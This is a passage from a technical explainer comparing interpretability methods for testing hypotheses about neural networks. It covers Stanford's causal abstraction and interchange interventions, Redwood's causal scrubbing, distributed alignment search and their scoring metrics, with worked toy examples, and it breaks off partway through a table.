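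Stanford's early papers changed one high-level node at a time. In the addition example, Geiger and colleagues test the location that should hold x + y, then the location that should hold z, and conclude that there are "no other interventions" left to test. But an experimenter could also change both at once.

The omission does no harm for that network if the two locations hold everything the output depends on. Swapping only the first location already combines its activation from one input with the second location's activation from another, so single swaps cover every combination. With more than two locations, single swaps miss some combinations.

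Jenner and colleagues show this with a network that contains five copies of the same computation. Each copy checks whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the output is the majority verdict. They pair it with a high-level model that gives the five nodes different jobs:

| Node | What the network computes | What the wrong high-level model computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Is the number between 5 and 10? | Is it at least 5? |
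| 3 and 4 | Is the number between 5 and 10? | Is it at most 10? |
| 5 | Is the number between 5 and 10? | Is it between 5 and 10? |
| Output | True if at least three nodes are true | True if at least four nodes are true |

The network and the high-level model give the same output on ordinary inputs. For 7, all five nodes are true in both graphs. For 1, every node in the network is false, and the high-level model has only nodes 3 and 4 true, which is too few to make its output true. The same happens for 18, except that the true nodes in the high-level model are 1 and 2.

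The network and the high-level model also give the same output after any swap of a single node. If the base input is between 5 and 10, at least four nodes remain true in each graph after the swap, so both output true. If it is outside that range, the network has at most one true node after the swap and the high-level model has at most three, so both output false. A researcher could therefore run every possible single-node swap and get a perfect score for an explanation that is wrong about four of the five nodes.

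Changing two nodes exposes the error. With 7 as the base input, we replace nodes 1 and 2 with their values from the source input 1. The two nodes become false in both graphs, leaving three true nodes. Three are enough for the network to output true, but the high-level model needs four, so it outputs false.

The hypothesis would still fail if we adjusted the threshold. We can keep 7 as the base input, but take the values of nodes 1 and 2 from the source input 18 and the value of node 3 from the source input 1. Nothing changes in the high-level model, because 18 is at least 5 and 1 is at most 10. In the network, all three nodes become false and the output flips, because neither 18 nor 1 is between 5 and 10.

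*Causal Abstraction* therefore allows any number of source inputs. An experimenter picks separate groups of nodes X1 to Xk and source inputs s1 to sk, runs the model on each sj to get the values of Xj, and then fixes all the groups to those values at once. The paper also defines a recursive version, in which the run that supplies a replacement can itself include swaps.

Changing several nodes together also tests the nodes that the hypothesis leaves out. If an experimenter fixes both A and B in the toy network, the base input can affect D only through C. The high-level model implies that changing the base input will then leave the output the same, so if the output changes, C matters.

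With n inputs and k nodes to swap together, there are n^(k+1) ways to choose the base and source inputs. With 100 inputs and five nodes, that is a trillion combinations, so researchers test only a sample. Jenner and colleagues think a fairly small sample is plausibly good enough, but they are unsure how much sampling weakens the test.

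## Redwood's test: replacing everything the explanation says can be replaced

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that shouldn't hurt the network's performance if the hypothesis is right. If all that matters about A is whether x1 exceeds 3, A's activation on one input where x1 exceeds 3 should work as well as its activation on any other such input. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and then measures how well the network performs.

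### The conditions on a hypothesis

In a hypothesis (G, I, c), the correspondence c gives each node of the high-level model its own partner in the network's graph and preserves the arrows between them. Redwood Research adds two further conditions:

- G must give the value f(x) for every item x in the dataset D. Since f is usually the loss, G normally includes the correct label and the loss calculation as well as the network itself. Researchers can redraw the network's graph in a more convenient form if this condition still holds.
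- G and I must each have one input node and one output node, and c must pair input with input and output with output.

Together, these conditions mean that G contains a copy of I that runs from input to output. Redwood Research calls the nodes in this copy "important". Arrows outside the copy are unimportant, even if the nodes at both ends are important. In the toy network, x1 and B are both important, but B should not depend on x1.

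When A is paired with "x1 exceeds 3", causal scrubbing splits the dataset by whether x1 exceeds 3 and tests whether A's activations are interchangeable within each group. This is a weaker claim than the one the pairing suggests, which is that A's activation represents whether x1 exceeds 3. Pairing A with "x1 is at most 3" would produce the same two groups, and so the same test. Redwood Research thinks this is enough to test the hypotheses it cares about, though not enough to eliminate every incorrect one.

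### Two kinds of replacement

Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist". It rules out certain swaps, and a tester is free to make all the others.

One kind of permitted swap replaces an important node's activation with its activation on an input that gives the matching high-level node the same value. If the base input is (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because x1 exceeds 3 on both inputs. We can also replace D's activation this way, because "A or B" is true on both, but not B's, because x2 exceeds 3 only on (5, 6, 7).

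The other kind of replacement applies to anything the hypothesis treats as unimportant, which can take its value from any input. This covers C's activation, x2 and x3 as inputs to A, and x1 and x3 as inputs to B.

The first kind of swap tests what information a node carries. Suppose A really computes whether x1 exceeds 4, and the labels follow that rule too. Purely random replacements could not reveal this. Causal scrubbing draws the replacement from inputs where x1 exceeds 3. If x1 takes each whole number from 0 to 9 equally often, one in six of these draws has x1 = 4. On (8, 0, 4), such a draw turns A false. B is already false, so the network predicts "false" for an item labeled "true", and the loss rises.

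### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works back towards the input. In the version below, a node's parents are the nodes that feed directly into it.

```
scrub(u, x)          u is a node of I, x is an item from D

 1   Let n be the partner of u in G.
 2   If n is the input node, return x.
 3   Draw a random item r from D.
 4   For each parent p of n:
 5       If p is the partner of a parent q of u:
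 6           Draw a random item y from D
             on which q has the same value as on x.
 7           Set p to scrub(q, y).
 8       Otherwise:
 9           Set p to its activation on r.
10   Return the value that n computes from its parents.
```

A run begins by drawing a random item x and calling scrub on the output node of I. Line 1 finds the part of G to compute, and line 2 stops the recursion at the input. Line 3 draws an item that is used later to compute the values of the unimportant parents.

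Lines 5 to 7 deal with the important parents. For each one, the algorithm separately picks a random item y from those that agree with x on the matching high-level node. It then calls itself on that parent with y in place of x, so everything further upstream has to agree with y rather than the original x.

In lines 8 and 9, the algorithm runs the network normally on r and copies the activations of the unimportant parents, without any further swaps upstream. Line 10 then applies the network's own computation to this mixture of values.

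The call on the output node returns one value of f, usually a loss. The average of these values over many runs is the scrubbed expectation. If the hypothesis is right, this average should be close to the ordinary average of f over D. The loss recovered expresses the gap between the two averages as a percentage.

Making all the swaps together gives a single result for the whole explanation. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, one of the authors wondered whether something simpler would have worked, but guessed not because they saw no other way to get one number for an entire explanation.

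The unimportant parents of a node all share the random item r. Redwood Research adopted this rule because the result would otherwise depend on how a researcher drew G. For example, an attention layer can be drawn as a single node or as one node for each head. If every unimportant node had its own random item, drawing the heads separately would mix head outputs from different inputs, while drawing the layer as a single node would not, even though the network is the same.

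This choice can change the test's result. Suppose D has two unimportant parents whose activations always add up to zero. They still cancel if both come from the same random item, but usually not if they come from different items, and the nonzero sum may then disrupt D. The restatement of the algorithm in *Causal Abstraction* draws a separate item for each unimportant parent, so it tests a stronger claim than Redwood's version does. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes another method developed at Redwood, which instead uses one replacement input for all the unimportant parts of the network.

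### One run on the toy network

To follow a run, we give x1, x2 and x3 their own nodes, each of which feeds into A, B and C. Let the first item be (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". The algorithm might then make these draws:

| Value to compute | What the drawn item must match | Item drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | "A or B" is true, as on (5, 6, 7) | (9, 5, 1) |
| A, feeding into D | x1 exceeds 3, as on (9, 5, 1) | (8, 0, 4) |
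| x2 and x3, feeding into A | Nothing | (4, 7, 2) |
| B, feeding into D | x2 exceeds 3, as on (9, 5, 1) | (2, 6, 3) |
| x1 and x3, feeding into B | Nothing | (0, 1, 5) |
| C, feeding into D | Nothing | (1, 2, 9) |

The x1 that feeds into A must match (8, 0, 4) exactly, so it is 8, and A receives 8, 7 and 2. Similarly, B receives 0, 6 and 5. C has its activation on (1, 2, 9), and D combines the three results. If the hypothesis is right, A and B both have activations that work as "true", C makes no difference, and the network still predicts "true". The algorithm also draws an item for the label, but that item must have the same label, so the correct answer does not change.

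The numbers in this run come from five different inputs, none of which is (5, 6, 7). That input affected the prediction only by determining which items the algorithm could draw for D, which in turn determined the possible draws for A and B.

The draw for D also preserves a relationship between A and B. Both have to agree with the same item, (9, 5, 1), so they are true together as often in the scrubbed runs as in the dataset. Scrubbing doesn't harm D if D relies on that pattern, but it destroys more detailed patterns that D might rely on, such as x1 and x2 usually being equal, because the 8 and the 6 come from unrelated items.

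Chan and colleagues give an equivalent mathematical description. Each node of the high-level model receives the same combinations of values, with the same frequencies, as it would on ordinary data. The inputs are otherwise as random as possible, which means they follow the constrained maximum-entropy distribution.

Testing larger explanations can involve mixing many more inputs. One of Redwood Research's hypotheses is about a small transformer that checks whether the parentheses in a string balance. A single run can combine 51 inputs: 42 for one attention head (one per position in the string), four for each of two other heads, and one for everything else.

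A follow-up post, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, checked the algorithm on artificial graphs whose workings were known. One graph added four digits from left to right. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for every order in which the digits could be added, and drew 10,000 samples. The correct order gave a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 when they shuffled the labels. As expected, swapping the first two digits made no difference, because their sum stays the same. Other changes raised the error, and the increase was larger when the hypothesis got more of the computation wrong.

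For example, with the digits 4, 9, 6 and 1, the graph's first sum is 4 + 9 = 13. A hypothesis that the graph adds the digits in reverse order implies that the first sum is 1 + 6 = 7. It therefore lets the algorithm take this node's activation from the digits 0, 2, 3 and 4, whose last two also add up to 7. But the graph's first sum on those digits is 0 + 2 = 2, so the swap replaces 13 with 2.

### Treeification and its cost

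In the run on the toy network, A received 8 for x1 and B received 0. This can't happen in a normal run, because each node has only one value. Redwood explains such runs by treeifying the graph, which means giving each path from input to output its own copy of the nodes and of the input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe doing this by copying any node whose output goes to several places, along with everything upstream of it, until each destination has its own copy.

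A four-node graph is enough to show the effect. Let X be the input, and let

P = 2X, Q = P + X, Y = P + Q.

If X is 1, then P is 2, Q is 3 and Y is 5. There are three paths from X to Y. One goes through P alone, another through P and then Q, and the last through Q alone. The treeified graph has a separate input for each:

Y = 2x₁ + (2x₂ + x₃).

If all three inputs are 1, Y is still 5. With 1, 10 and 100, Y is 2 + 20 + 100 = 122.

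Ordinary swaps on the original graph can't mix three inputs in this way, because they leave Y depending on at most two. If we run the graph on 100 and replace P with its value on 10, both Q and Y receive the new P, which gives 20 + 120 = 140. If we take P and Q from two different source inputs, Y no longer depends on the base input.

We can combine three inputs if the run that supplies a replacement value can itself contain a swap. We first run the graph on 100 with P taken from 10, and save Q's value of 120. In a new run, we take P from 1, set Q to 120, and get 122. *Causal Abstraction* describes causal scrubbing this way, as a series of nested interchange interventions.

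Separate copies let a hypothesis treat a node as important on one path and unimportant on another. Suppose someone thinks Y uses P but Q doesn't use it. We can change x₂ from 1 to 10 and leave the other two inputs at 1. Y rises from 5 to 23, so the hypothesis is wrong. Replacing P everywhere would also have changed Y, but it wouldn't have shown whether Q was responsible.

The amount of computation depends on the number of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the example of a network with two layers, each of which adds its result to its own input. A path can go through or around each layer, so there are four paths, and every additional layer doubles the number. Ten layers give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion.

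Redwood's algorithm follows one path at a time instead of building the whole tree, and it goes further upstream only through important nodes. Testing a small explanation of a large network can therefore take little computation. But if the explanation has many branches that split and rejoin, the algorithm computes the same nodes again on every path. Replying to a comment on Redwood Research's post, a co-author confirmed that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation in the worst case, and said that Redwood had made several attempts to fix this.

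For this reason, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for "somewhat complicated" hypotheses. It introduces ACDC, an algorithm that searches for the connections a behaviour depends on by removing them one at a time. ACDC was inspired by causal scrubbing but considers only hypotheses about whether a path matters, not about what information it carries. It never swaps the important nodes, and it takes all the unimportant activations from the same second input. This makes each test quick, but a realistic network has so many connections that the search still takes a while.

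### What the high-level model is for

Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose the swaps. The model's arrows determine which parents are important, and its values determine which items count as equivalent. *Causal Abstraction* emphasises that the algorithm performs no interventions on this model. The algorithm also doesn't compare the model's output with the network's, so the two can be of different kinds. For example, G might return a loss of 0.37 while the high-level model returns only "true" or "false".

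Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve performance if the hypothesis is correct, so a drop in performance is evidence against it. Stanford's test also makes swaps that should change the answer, and checks that the answer changes as the high-level model predicts.

A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether the method could also include interventions that ought to change the network's behaviour. The reply was that this might be a good idea but could put the network into states very unlike its normal ones. A hypothesis might then fail the test even though it correctly explained how the network handles ordinary data.

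### Limits that come from the choice of swaps

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that have exactly the same value for a feature, which is a problem for continuous features. Suppose a node represents a temperature. Its activations at 20.31 and 20.32 degrees should be almost interchangeable, but the algorithm won't swap them. If no two items in the dataset have the same temperature, each item can only be swapped with itself, and the node goes untested.

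Redwood Research sees an inconsistency here, because its method requires perfect agreement when choosing swaps but accepts hypotheses that preserve performance only imperfectly. It experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis makes some swaps more likely than others, so that 20.31 could usually be swapped with 20.32 and rarely with 35. A computer could also improve such a hypothesis through small adjustments, much as training improves a network. But several conceptual problems remained, including how to combine two hypotheses into one.

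The same difficulty arises with very specific features, even if they aren't continuous. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web. A hypothesis may imply that any other text with the same pattern could replace it, but causal scrubbing can't test this if the dataset contains no other. One solution would be to write suitable texts instead of searching for them in the data.

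Features that always occur together cause a different problem, because they divide the data into the same groups. Suppose x1 is always 1, 3, 6 or 8. Then x1 exceeds 3 exactly when it is even, so the hypothesis "A computes whether x1 is even" allows the same swaps as the correct one. Both get the same score, although they imply different outputs from A when x1 is 2 or 9. If two features nearly always occur together, the wrong hypothesis lowers the network's performance only a little. The test is better at telling features apart when they come from different parts of the input. Suppose x3 happened to be even whenever x1 exceeded 3. Under the hypothesis that A depends only on x3, x1 would be unimportant, so the algorithm would randomise the x1 value that A receives, and the network would perform worse.

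An explanation can also pass by allowing no replacements. If every node of the high-level model stores the whole input, no two different inputs give any node the same value. The scrubbed network is then identical to the original, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything. A good result is more impressive when the hypothesis allowed many replacements. A more specific hypothesis usually allows more of them, because it gives each node less information to preserve.

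Some false hypotheses pass because scrubbing removes something that was harming the network's performance. In one of Redwood Research's two examples, a network follows a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, and other parts of the network suppress the rule. On a dataset where the rule always works, those parts only do harm. An explanation that leaves them out allows the algorithm to randomise them, which improves performance and can hide the damage from also leaving out something useful.

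In the other example, a network adds two noise terms that are always equal, each with a variance of 1/4, so their sum has a variance of 1. If the hypothesis omits the connection between them, the algorithm draws them from different inputs and the variance of the sum falls to 1/2, making the scrubbed network less noisy than the real one.

Redwood Research hoped to catch such cases by letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. In the noise example, the adversary would point out that the two terms are equal. The algorithm would then have to draw them together, which would restore the full noise and lower the score. Buck Shlegeris, commenting on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, noted that a hypothesis permits many experiments and that standard causal scrubbing runs the one with the most swaps. He suggested that a tester could instead look for the permitted experiment that makes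 the hypothesis look worst, which he thought was equivalent to bringing in an adversary.

It is not clear how to do this in general, because the adversary may want to draw the network's graph differently from the original researcher, and the two graphs may have no common form. Chan and colleagues call this freedom to redraw the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

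## What units an explanation can refer to

Both tests swap activations at particular places in a network, so a researcher must first decide which parts of the network can be swapped. A transformer's code divides the network into layers, attention heads and neurons, but many explanations concern something else, such as one direction within an activation or the influence of one head on another. To test these explanations, causal scrubbing redraws the network's graph so that the relevant part becomes a node. Stanford's method mostly keeps the graph and allows more flexible alignments between the explanation's variables and the network's activations.

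### Merging and splitting nodes

Redwood pairs each node of the high-level model with exactly one node of G, while a Stanford alignment can pair it with a group of nodes. A researcher using Redwood's method can get much the same effect by redrawing G so that several neurons form one node. Redwood merged nearly all of the transformer that checks parentheses this way. The network's final activation is a sum that includes one term for each attention head, and the hypothesis treats only three of those terms as important. The redrawn graph therefore has just five computations, one of which combines all the unimportant terms.

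A researcher can also split a node. Suppose someone has a formula f that they believe captures what matters about an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately. (This f is a guess about one component, not the behaviour to be explained.) Replying to a comment on the post, a co-author gave this way of writing the guess into the graph:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x)).

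The equation is true whatever f is, so the network's output stays the same. The hypothesis is then that f(x) matters and that the second term, the error of the guess, does not. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing the error with its value on a random input.

Suppose the MLP returns 6.1 on the input 2 and 14.8 on the input 5. If the guess is f(x) = 3x, the errors are 0.1 and −0.2. Running the network on 2 with the error from 5 gives 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, which is close to the true value of 6.1. If the guess is f(x) = x, the errors are 4.1 and 9.8, and the same swap gives 2 + 9.8 = 11.8, which is far from 6.1. Scrubbing destroys the information in the error term, and a poor guess leaves important information there.

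To make a claim about one direction in the MLP's output, a researcher lets f(x) be the part of the output in that direction. The pieces can also be factors instead of terms in a sum. If MLP(x) were equal to h(x) × g(x), a hypothesis could treat h(x) and g(x) separately, though the co-author said that Redwood had not yet needed to do this.

Redwood Research used an estimate of this kind for one head in the parentheses network. Redwood thought the head measured the proportion of parentheses that are open. A function turns that proportion into a predicted output for the head, and under the hypothesis the rest of the output, the error term, is unimportant. The algorithm can therefore swap error terms between inputs even when no two inputs have the same proportion, which partly avoids the problem with continuous features.

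### Claims about connections

An attention head has three inputs. Its query and keys determine which position in the text it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from there. All three come from the same stream of activations, so the claim "this head uses the output of the previous layer" doesn't specify what the head uses it for.

Redwood Research's first hypothesis about an induction head in a two-layer network specifies where the head's query, keys and values come from. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. At the second "Harry", the head's query carries the current word. At "Potter", its key carries the previous word, which is also "Harry". The two match, so the head attends to "Potter" and copies a value that carries that word. Under this hypothesis, the query and values come straight from the network's initial representation of each word, while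 the keys come only from the part of the first attention layer's output produced by attending one position back. With separate nodes for the query, keys and values, causal scrubbing can randomise what the first layer adds to the query and values while preserving what it adds to the keys.

A hypothesis can also claim that a head matters only through its effect on one later component. In a transformer, each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so a head in the first layer can affect every later head. If a researcher thinks that it matters only to head 5 in the next layer, they draw the first-layer head twice. One copy feeds head 5 and corresponds to a part of the high-level model, while the other feeds everything else and receives a random input because it corresponds to nothing in that model. Treeification makes such copies for every path.

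Replacing a head's activation everywhere cannot test this claim. The choice between nodes and connections also affects the results for real explanations. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 consists of particular connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the activations of whole nodes. In their test, the circuit kept 87% of the network's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations along individual connections instead, the scores were substantially higher. Using the word positions specified by the circuit, they found a median score well over 100%, so the circuit's preference for the correct name was typically stronger than the full network's. Miller and colleagues recommend testing any circuit that consists of connections by intervening on connections.

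Stanford's alignments pair variables with variables, so claims about connections have to enter through the experiment. *Causal Abstraction* does this with recursive interchange interventions. In the small graph P = 2X, Q = P + X, Y = P + Q, treeification isolated the effect of P on Y through Q by giving that path its own input. Two runs of the original graph do the same, with 1 as the base input and 10 as the source input:

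1. Run the graph on 1, but give P its value from the source input, which is 20. Q becomes 21.
2. Run the graph on 1 again, leave P at its normal value of 2, and set Q to 21. Y becomes 23.

In a larger network, P might also affect Q through other nodes. The experimenter can hold those nodes at their base values during the first run, so that the change reaches Q only through the direct connection.

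The paper's restatement of causal scrubbing also concerns connections. The arrows of the high-level model specify a set of connections in the network, but the algorithm intervenes on every connection, including those outside the set. The restatement allows several network nodes to share one high-level node, while Redwood's original definition requires merging those nodes first.

### When a redrawn graph no longer describes the network

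Redwood requires only that G produce the same outputs as the network, which permits some very unhelpful graphs. For example, a researcher may redraw the network that picks the larger of x1 and x2 as a graph that compares each number with 3 separately, because the outputs always match. The OR hypothesis then gets a perfect score, although it is wrong about the trained network. Redwood acknowledges that a researcher could even replace the whole network with a table that lists its output for every input. Redwood says causal scrubbing checks whether a given interpretation is faithful and was never meant to guarantee that the interpretation describes a mechanism.

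In the comments under Jenner and colleagues' comparison of the methods, someone who had worked with causal scrubbing saw no reason to treat the usual graph of a network as special, or to assume that attention heads are the right units. The commenter added that other methods could also use redrawn graphs but do not encourage it. Jenner replied that if researchers may use any graph with the same outputs, their hypotheses are no longer precise claims about the original computation. He also said he was confused about what counts as rewriting the graph, since the original computation may have no single correct graph.

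The commenter cared about the graph only because it supplies causal relationships and breaks the network into pieces that are easier to search and reason about. But the commenter agreed that some uses might require limits on the graph. Suppose a network predicts what several sensors will report about a diamond, and a researcher hopes to find the one place where the network represents the diamond itself. A graph with a separate copy of that representation for each sensor would hide that all the predictions share a source.

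Redwood's own examples seem much safer than its definition. Splitting a sum into its terms, or merging several neurons, gives nodes whose values anyone can calculate from the network's activations. Even in the split with a guessed formula, the error term is the difference between the guess and the MLP's actual output, so a bad guess shows up in the score. The OR graph has no such link to the network's activations. The formal definition doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of redrawing, so readers of a causal scrubbing result need to check the graph as well as the score.

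### Variables spread across neurons

Stanford's groups of neurons cannot overlap, which is a problem if two variables are spread over the same neurons. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example. The input is two bits, u and v, and the output is true only if both are 1. Between input and output are two neurons, N1 and N2, which store the bits in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

| u | v | N1 | N2 | Output |
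|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | true |

Suppose a researcher pairs u with N1 and v with N2. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0). Taking u from the source makes both bits 1 in the high-level model, so that model outputs true. Taking N1 from the source gives the network the activation (0.94, 0.94), which doesn't represent any pair of bits, and the network outputs false. The hypothesis fails even though the network stores both bits perfectly.

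Rotating the activations before the swap fixes this. Turning them back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Undoing the rotation then gives (1.28, 0.60), for which the network outputs true. Each variable now corresponds to a direction, and both neurons contribute to both directions.

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), by several of the Stanford researchers, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of coordinates, k, to hold the high-level variable. The method then repeats these steps, where R is the rotation:

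1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the layer's activations, h_base and h_source.
2. Rotate both, giving R·h_base and R·h_source.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of R·h_base with those of R·h_source.
4. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the layer, and finish the run on the base input.
5. Make the matching swap in the high-level model and call its output y.
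6. Adjust R slightly so that the network gives y a higher probability.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss = −Σ log p(y | base input, swap),

where the sum runs over many combinations of base and source inputs. Only R changes, and the network's weights stay as they were. If the high-level model has several variables in the same layer, each gets its own block of coordinates. As Grant and colleagues describe it, a further block holds whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps that played no part in training.

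The number of coordinates, k, matters because too few may not hold the whole variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each of several values of k and keeps the best. An extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with the rotation.

DAS learns a direction instead of searching through possible groups of neurons. Redwood's redrawn graphs can express the same claim about a direction, but somebody has to propose the direction first. The original DAS experiments found subspaces (sets of directions) that perfectly matched their high-level variables. One variable recorded whether two objects were equal, and another recorded the entailment relation between two words. The equality subspace did not break down into representations of the two objects, but the entailment subspace consisted of smaller parts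 that represented the individual words. A perfect match therefore does not show that a subspace is the smallest meaningful unit.

### The dispute over subspace patching

DAS looks for a direction that produces the right output when swapped, but the network might not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can activate a "dormant parallel pathway", which has no role on ordinary inputs, and so make the network behave as if a feature had changed.

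An activation of three numbers, (a, b, c), shows how this could happen. Let a feature be either 1 or −1. Both a and c equal the feature, b is always 0, and the network's output is c + 2b. The output therefore depends on c but not a, and would also change if b did. Suppose the base input gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and the source input gives (−1, 0, −1). Swapping only the part of the activation along the direction that points equally along a and b gives (0, −1, 1). The output is then 1 − 2 = −1, exactly what it would be if the feature had changed, even though c, which carries the feature to the output, is unchanged.

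A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that this direction represents the feature, and training a rotation could well find it. In this case, swapping a and b separately reveals the mistake. The network does not use a, and b is 0 on both inputs, so neither swap has any effect. Makelov and colleagues examined what further evidence a researcher needs before calling a subspace faithful. They did not conclude that swapping subspaces is inherently unsuitable for interpretability.

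Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind DAS, contested the "interpretability illusion" arguments in a 2024 reply. Geiger also became a co-author of the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper that appeared at a conference that year. The example above suggests why the dispute was hard to settle with IIA alone. Swapping along the misleading direction gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so it gets the same score as swapping c.

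### How much the alignment itself can do

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, not just rotations, which are fairly limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it unless the map is restricted in some way.

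Two of the assumptions help explain why. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Each activation then identifies the input, which determines the value of every variable in the high-level model. This rules out a common way for a hypothesis to fail, in which two inputs give the same activation but need different high-level values. The second is that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that leads to it. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the output the high-level model requires and insert an activation that makes the network produce it. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

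The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the activation unchanged and assigns whole neurons to variables. The next is linear, as in DAS. The most flexible is an invertible neural network.

Their first task was hierarchical equality, the comparison of two pairs of objects. They trained a small three-layer network to an accuracy above 99%. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step,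 IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

The second task was indirect-object identification in four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. With these maps, every model reached an IIA of 100% when its weights were random, and the two smaller models scored somewhat lower after training. The largest model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores followed its performance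 much more closely.

These results are strong evidence that a high IIA means little when the map is powerful enough to do the task itself. They are weaker evidence against DAS with rotations, which gave more sensible results in the same experiments. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also have supplied part of the answer.

Testing on new data helps if the data are different enough from the training data. The non-linear maps worked on prompts that were not in the training data, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. But when Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned something about the training names rather than how the model tracks names in general.

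Probes raised the same difficulty earlier. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself never computes, and researchers did not agree on how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Their results inclined them to believe this for the indirect-object task, but they could not justify it formally. Without such a reason, a researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled rule for doing so.

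## How partial success is scored

*Causal Abstraction* calls partial success "graded faithfulness". Redwood measures it with loss recovered. Stanford now uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but its first experiments measured how much of the dataset a hypothesis could cover without failing.

### Loss recovered

Let L_net be the average loss of the unmodified network and L_scrub its average loss after scrubbing. Let L_rand be the network's average loss when someone shuffles the correct labels, so that each prediction is marked against the label of a random input. Then

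loss recovered = (L_rand − L_scrub) / (L_rand − L_net).

A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. A score of 0% means that the scrubbed network had the same average loss as the original network evaluated against shuffled labels. Redwood chose this baseline to represent complete ignorance, since scrubbing would produce exactly this loss if a hypothesis treated the network's output as unrelated to its input. The score exceeds 100% if scrubbing lowers the loss and is negative if the scrubbed network does worse than the baseline. Redwood treats the percentage as a convenient way to compare losses and does not think it means much as a fraction.

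The baseline can be easy to beat. The network that checks parentheses is very confident, so it gets a heavy penalty whenever its answer is marked wrong. Redwood Research gives the network's normal loss as 0.0003 and its loss under the most detailed hypothesis, which scored 72%, as 1.22. These figures imply a baseline loss of about 4.4. A program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance, which is the share of strings in the dataset that balance, would have a loss of 0.573 and score about 87% on Redwood's scale.

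A co-author acknowledged in a comment that the scrubbed network did worse than a constant guess, and that the write-up should have included the comparison. The co-author still thought the result was meaningful because the scrubbed network still made extremely confident predictions. They expected that rescaling its outputs alone would make it do much better than the constant guess. Another commenter replied that other people would need a lot of convincing before they cared about a score like this.

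### Interchange intervention accuracy and the largest consistent set

Interchange intervention accuracy is a simple proportion:

IIA = (swaps after which the two outputs agree) / (swaps tried).

A score of 100% means the network and the high-level model agree after every swap tried, and 0% means they never agree. The formula doesn't subtract a baseline, so guessing between two equally common answers scores about 50%. It also ignores the correct labels, so the network and the high-level model count as agreeing when they make the same mistake.

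Stanford's first experiments, on BERT, used a different score. Imagine each input as a point, and join two points if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A set of inputs is consistent if every pair in it is joined, and mathematicians call such a set a clique. The score is

(size of the largest consistent set) / (number of inputs).

A score of 100% means that the hypothesis never fails on the dataset. The score is rarely exactly 0%, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. Any input on which the network and the high-level model normally agree therefore forms a consistent set of one. A score of 40% means that the hypothesis passes every swap within a subset containing 40% of the data, which is more informative than an average success rate of 40%. But finding the largest consistent set becomes extremely slow as the number of inputs grows.

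### The three scores on one small dataset

In this invented example, a network sorts four animals, two birds and two fish, and its loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The hypothesis is that one node stores whether the animal is a bird or a fish, and that the network outputs whatever that node stores. Causal scrubbing may therefore swap the node's activation between the two birds or between the two fish. The table shows one run for each animal, using the node's activation from the other animal in its group.

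| Animal | Correct answer | Network's answer | Answer after scrubbing | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
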